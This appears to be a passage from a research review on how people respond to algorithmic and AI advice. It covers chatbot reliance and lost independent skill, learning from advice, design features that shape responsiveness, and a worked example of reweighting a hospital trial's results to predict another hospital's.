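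People can also get worse at a task when a tool does it for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the solutions. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and set three more.

In the first experiment, former chatbot users solved 57% of the last three problems and people who had worked alone solved 74%. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. That removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those who could copy answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), which is still unlikely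 to be due to chance. Former users also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference in the second could be due to chance. A third experiment found similar effects on reading comprehension.

The loss of 6 points after 15 minutes may reflect less practice rather than a lost skill. Those working alone had just practised on 11 similar problems, while many chatbot users had not. The 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The few who said they had never used it solved 89%.

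People can also learn from advice. In Green and Chen's experiment, some participants made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's prediction. For both bail and loans, these first estimates were more accurate than those of people who never saw a prediction. They improved during the session in the bail version and right after the first case in the loan version. Expecting a prediction may have made participants more careful, as it did the Colombian loan committees, but the improvement suggests that they also learned from the predictions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call such learning a neglected advantage of taking advice.

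The results may differ because Green and Chen's participants had to do the task before they saw the prediction and could then compare the two, while people using the chatbot could skip the task entirely. If so, the effect of exposure on unaided decisions depends more on when people see the advice than on the field. An experiment could test this by keeping the tool and task the same and randomising only whether people answer before or after they see the advice.

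### Features that might explain the differences

If the field predicts responsiveness poorly, researchers need to know which features of a setting affect it. They have tested some features directly but have only plausible arguments for others.

People can learn how good a tool is only if they see outcomes, so showing them outcomes should make them more selective about following its advice. Berger and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI performed about 0.34 standard deviations better in studies that revealed the right answers, though the estimate is compatible with no difference. The difference was larger when the AI also provided explanations. But no study in their data randomised whether participants learned the answers. Green and Chen did randomise this, and found that learning the answers made people less accurate.

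These findings may both be right, because outcomes differ in how well they show whether a recommendation was accurate. The correct label for a photograph shows whether the AI was right, but one borrower's default is almost no evidence of whether a 20% risk was a good estimate. A radiologist who later sees a biopsy result is closer to the photograph case, and a loan officer is closer to the default case.

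How hard it is to overrule a recommendation probably matters too. Call workers in Allegheny County responded to the tool, and they needed approval to overrule its strongest recommendation. The Swiss caseworkers could overrule theirs without approval and did not respond to it. But the agencies also differed in their tools, aims and clients, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Green and Chen tested a mild version of this idea by filling in the algorithm's number as the participant's answer in advance. This made no significant difference to accuracy in either task, but participants could change the number without explaining why. Most laboratory experiments also let participants depart from the advice without giving a reason, so they may underestimate how far people will follow it when they have to defend their decisions. An agency could test this by requiring a random half of its staff to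 give written reasons for overruling the tool.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. This finding fits the models in which attention takes effort and contradicts Raji and Liu's capacity formula.

The evidence on expertise is harder to interpret. In the 2026 synthesis, people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, but in the 2024 synthesis the type of participant made no significant difference. The review *Advice taking in medical decision making* reports that people give more weight to their own judgement than to advice, and calls this one of the most consistent findings in research on advice. It also notes that most of the older studies tested members of the public on low-stakes everyday questions, and that researchers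 have only recently tested experts on problems from their own work.

Experts often know things that an algorithm doesn't, and they should follow it less when that knowledge is valuable. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people often fail to make this adjustment, relying on the algorithm too much when their own information is better and too little when it is worse. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes this as weighing advice naively. If people give an algorithm a similar weight everywhere, responsiveness may carry over between settings better than the benefit of following the algorithm does. For example, a weight that suits a recruiter who knows little about an applicant would be too high for a doctor who has just examined the patient.

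The form of advice has the clearest effects, because researchers can randomise it easily. Green and Chen's participants did best when they answered before seeing the prediction, and participants in Vicente and Matute's study made fewer errors after a warning. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites another experiment in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases. So two hospitals with the same algorithm could get different results if only one shows the score before the doctor examines the patient.

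How responsive staff appear also depends on what the tool replaces. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that an organisation without a predictive model may use fixed rules, such as giving priority to certain groups, or may rely on staff discretion. If a rule partly determined the earlier decisions, staff who drop it when the tool arrives will seem highly responsive, although they may never have been free to use their own judgement.

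### Reweighting a result for another hospital

When settings differ only in their mix of cases, researchers can adjust for the difference. Suppose hospital A ran a trial of a tool that recommends for or against a test. When the tool contradicted their default decision, doctors followed half of its recommendations to test but only a fifth of its recommendations not to test. Hospital B wants to know what would happen if it introduced the same tool.

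In both hospitals, the tool recommends the test for 500 of every 1,000 patients, but the doctors disagree with it in different cases. Doctors in A order few tests on their own, so they mostly disagree when the tool recommends testing, while doctors in B order many and mostly disagree when it recommends not testing.

| Per 1,000 patients | Recommendations to test | Recommendations not to test | Total |
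|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in A | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Switch rate in A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Disagreements in B | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Predicted switches in B | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The predicted switch rate in B is 55 out of 200, or about 0.28. Applying A's overall rate of 0.44 would have given 88 changed decisions instead of 55. B can count disagreements between the tool and its doctors before anyone sees a recommendation, by running the tool in the background and comparing its output with the doctors' usual decisions.

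The adjustment makes the prediction less certain because in three-quarters of B's disagreements the recommendation is not to test, and A's switch rate for such cases is estimated from only 50 disagreements per 1,000 patients.

It also assumes that doctors in B would respond to each type of recommendation as doctors in A did. Suppose B requires a senior doctor's approval for every override, and this raises the switch rates to 0.7 for recommendations to test and 0.5 for recommendations not to test. The recommendations would then change 110 decisions, twice the number predicted. No one could learn this from A's data, because no doctor in A needed approval.

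Differences in exposure cause a similar problem. Suppose doctors in A saw the recommendation for a random half of patients, and doctors in B see it for all of them. Raji and Liu's exposure formula with a slope of 0.5 predicts that B's doctors would change 105 decisions, while the capacity and trust formulas each predict fewer than 55. Reweighting can't show which prediction is right, because every doctor in A had about the same exposure.

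Reweighting also cannot make up for a small number of decision makers. Researchers could reweight the 1,891 cases from Dane County to match the mix of defendants in any other county, but they would still be using one judge's decisions to predict how other judges behave.
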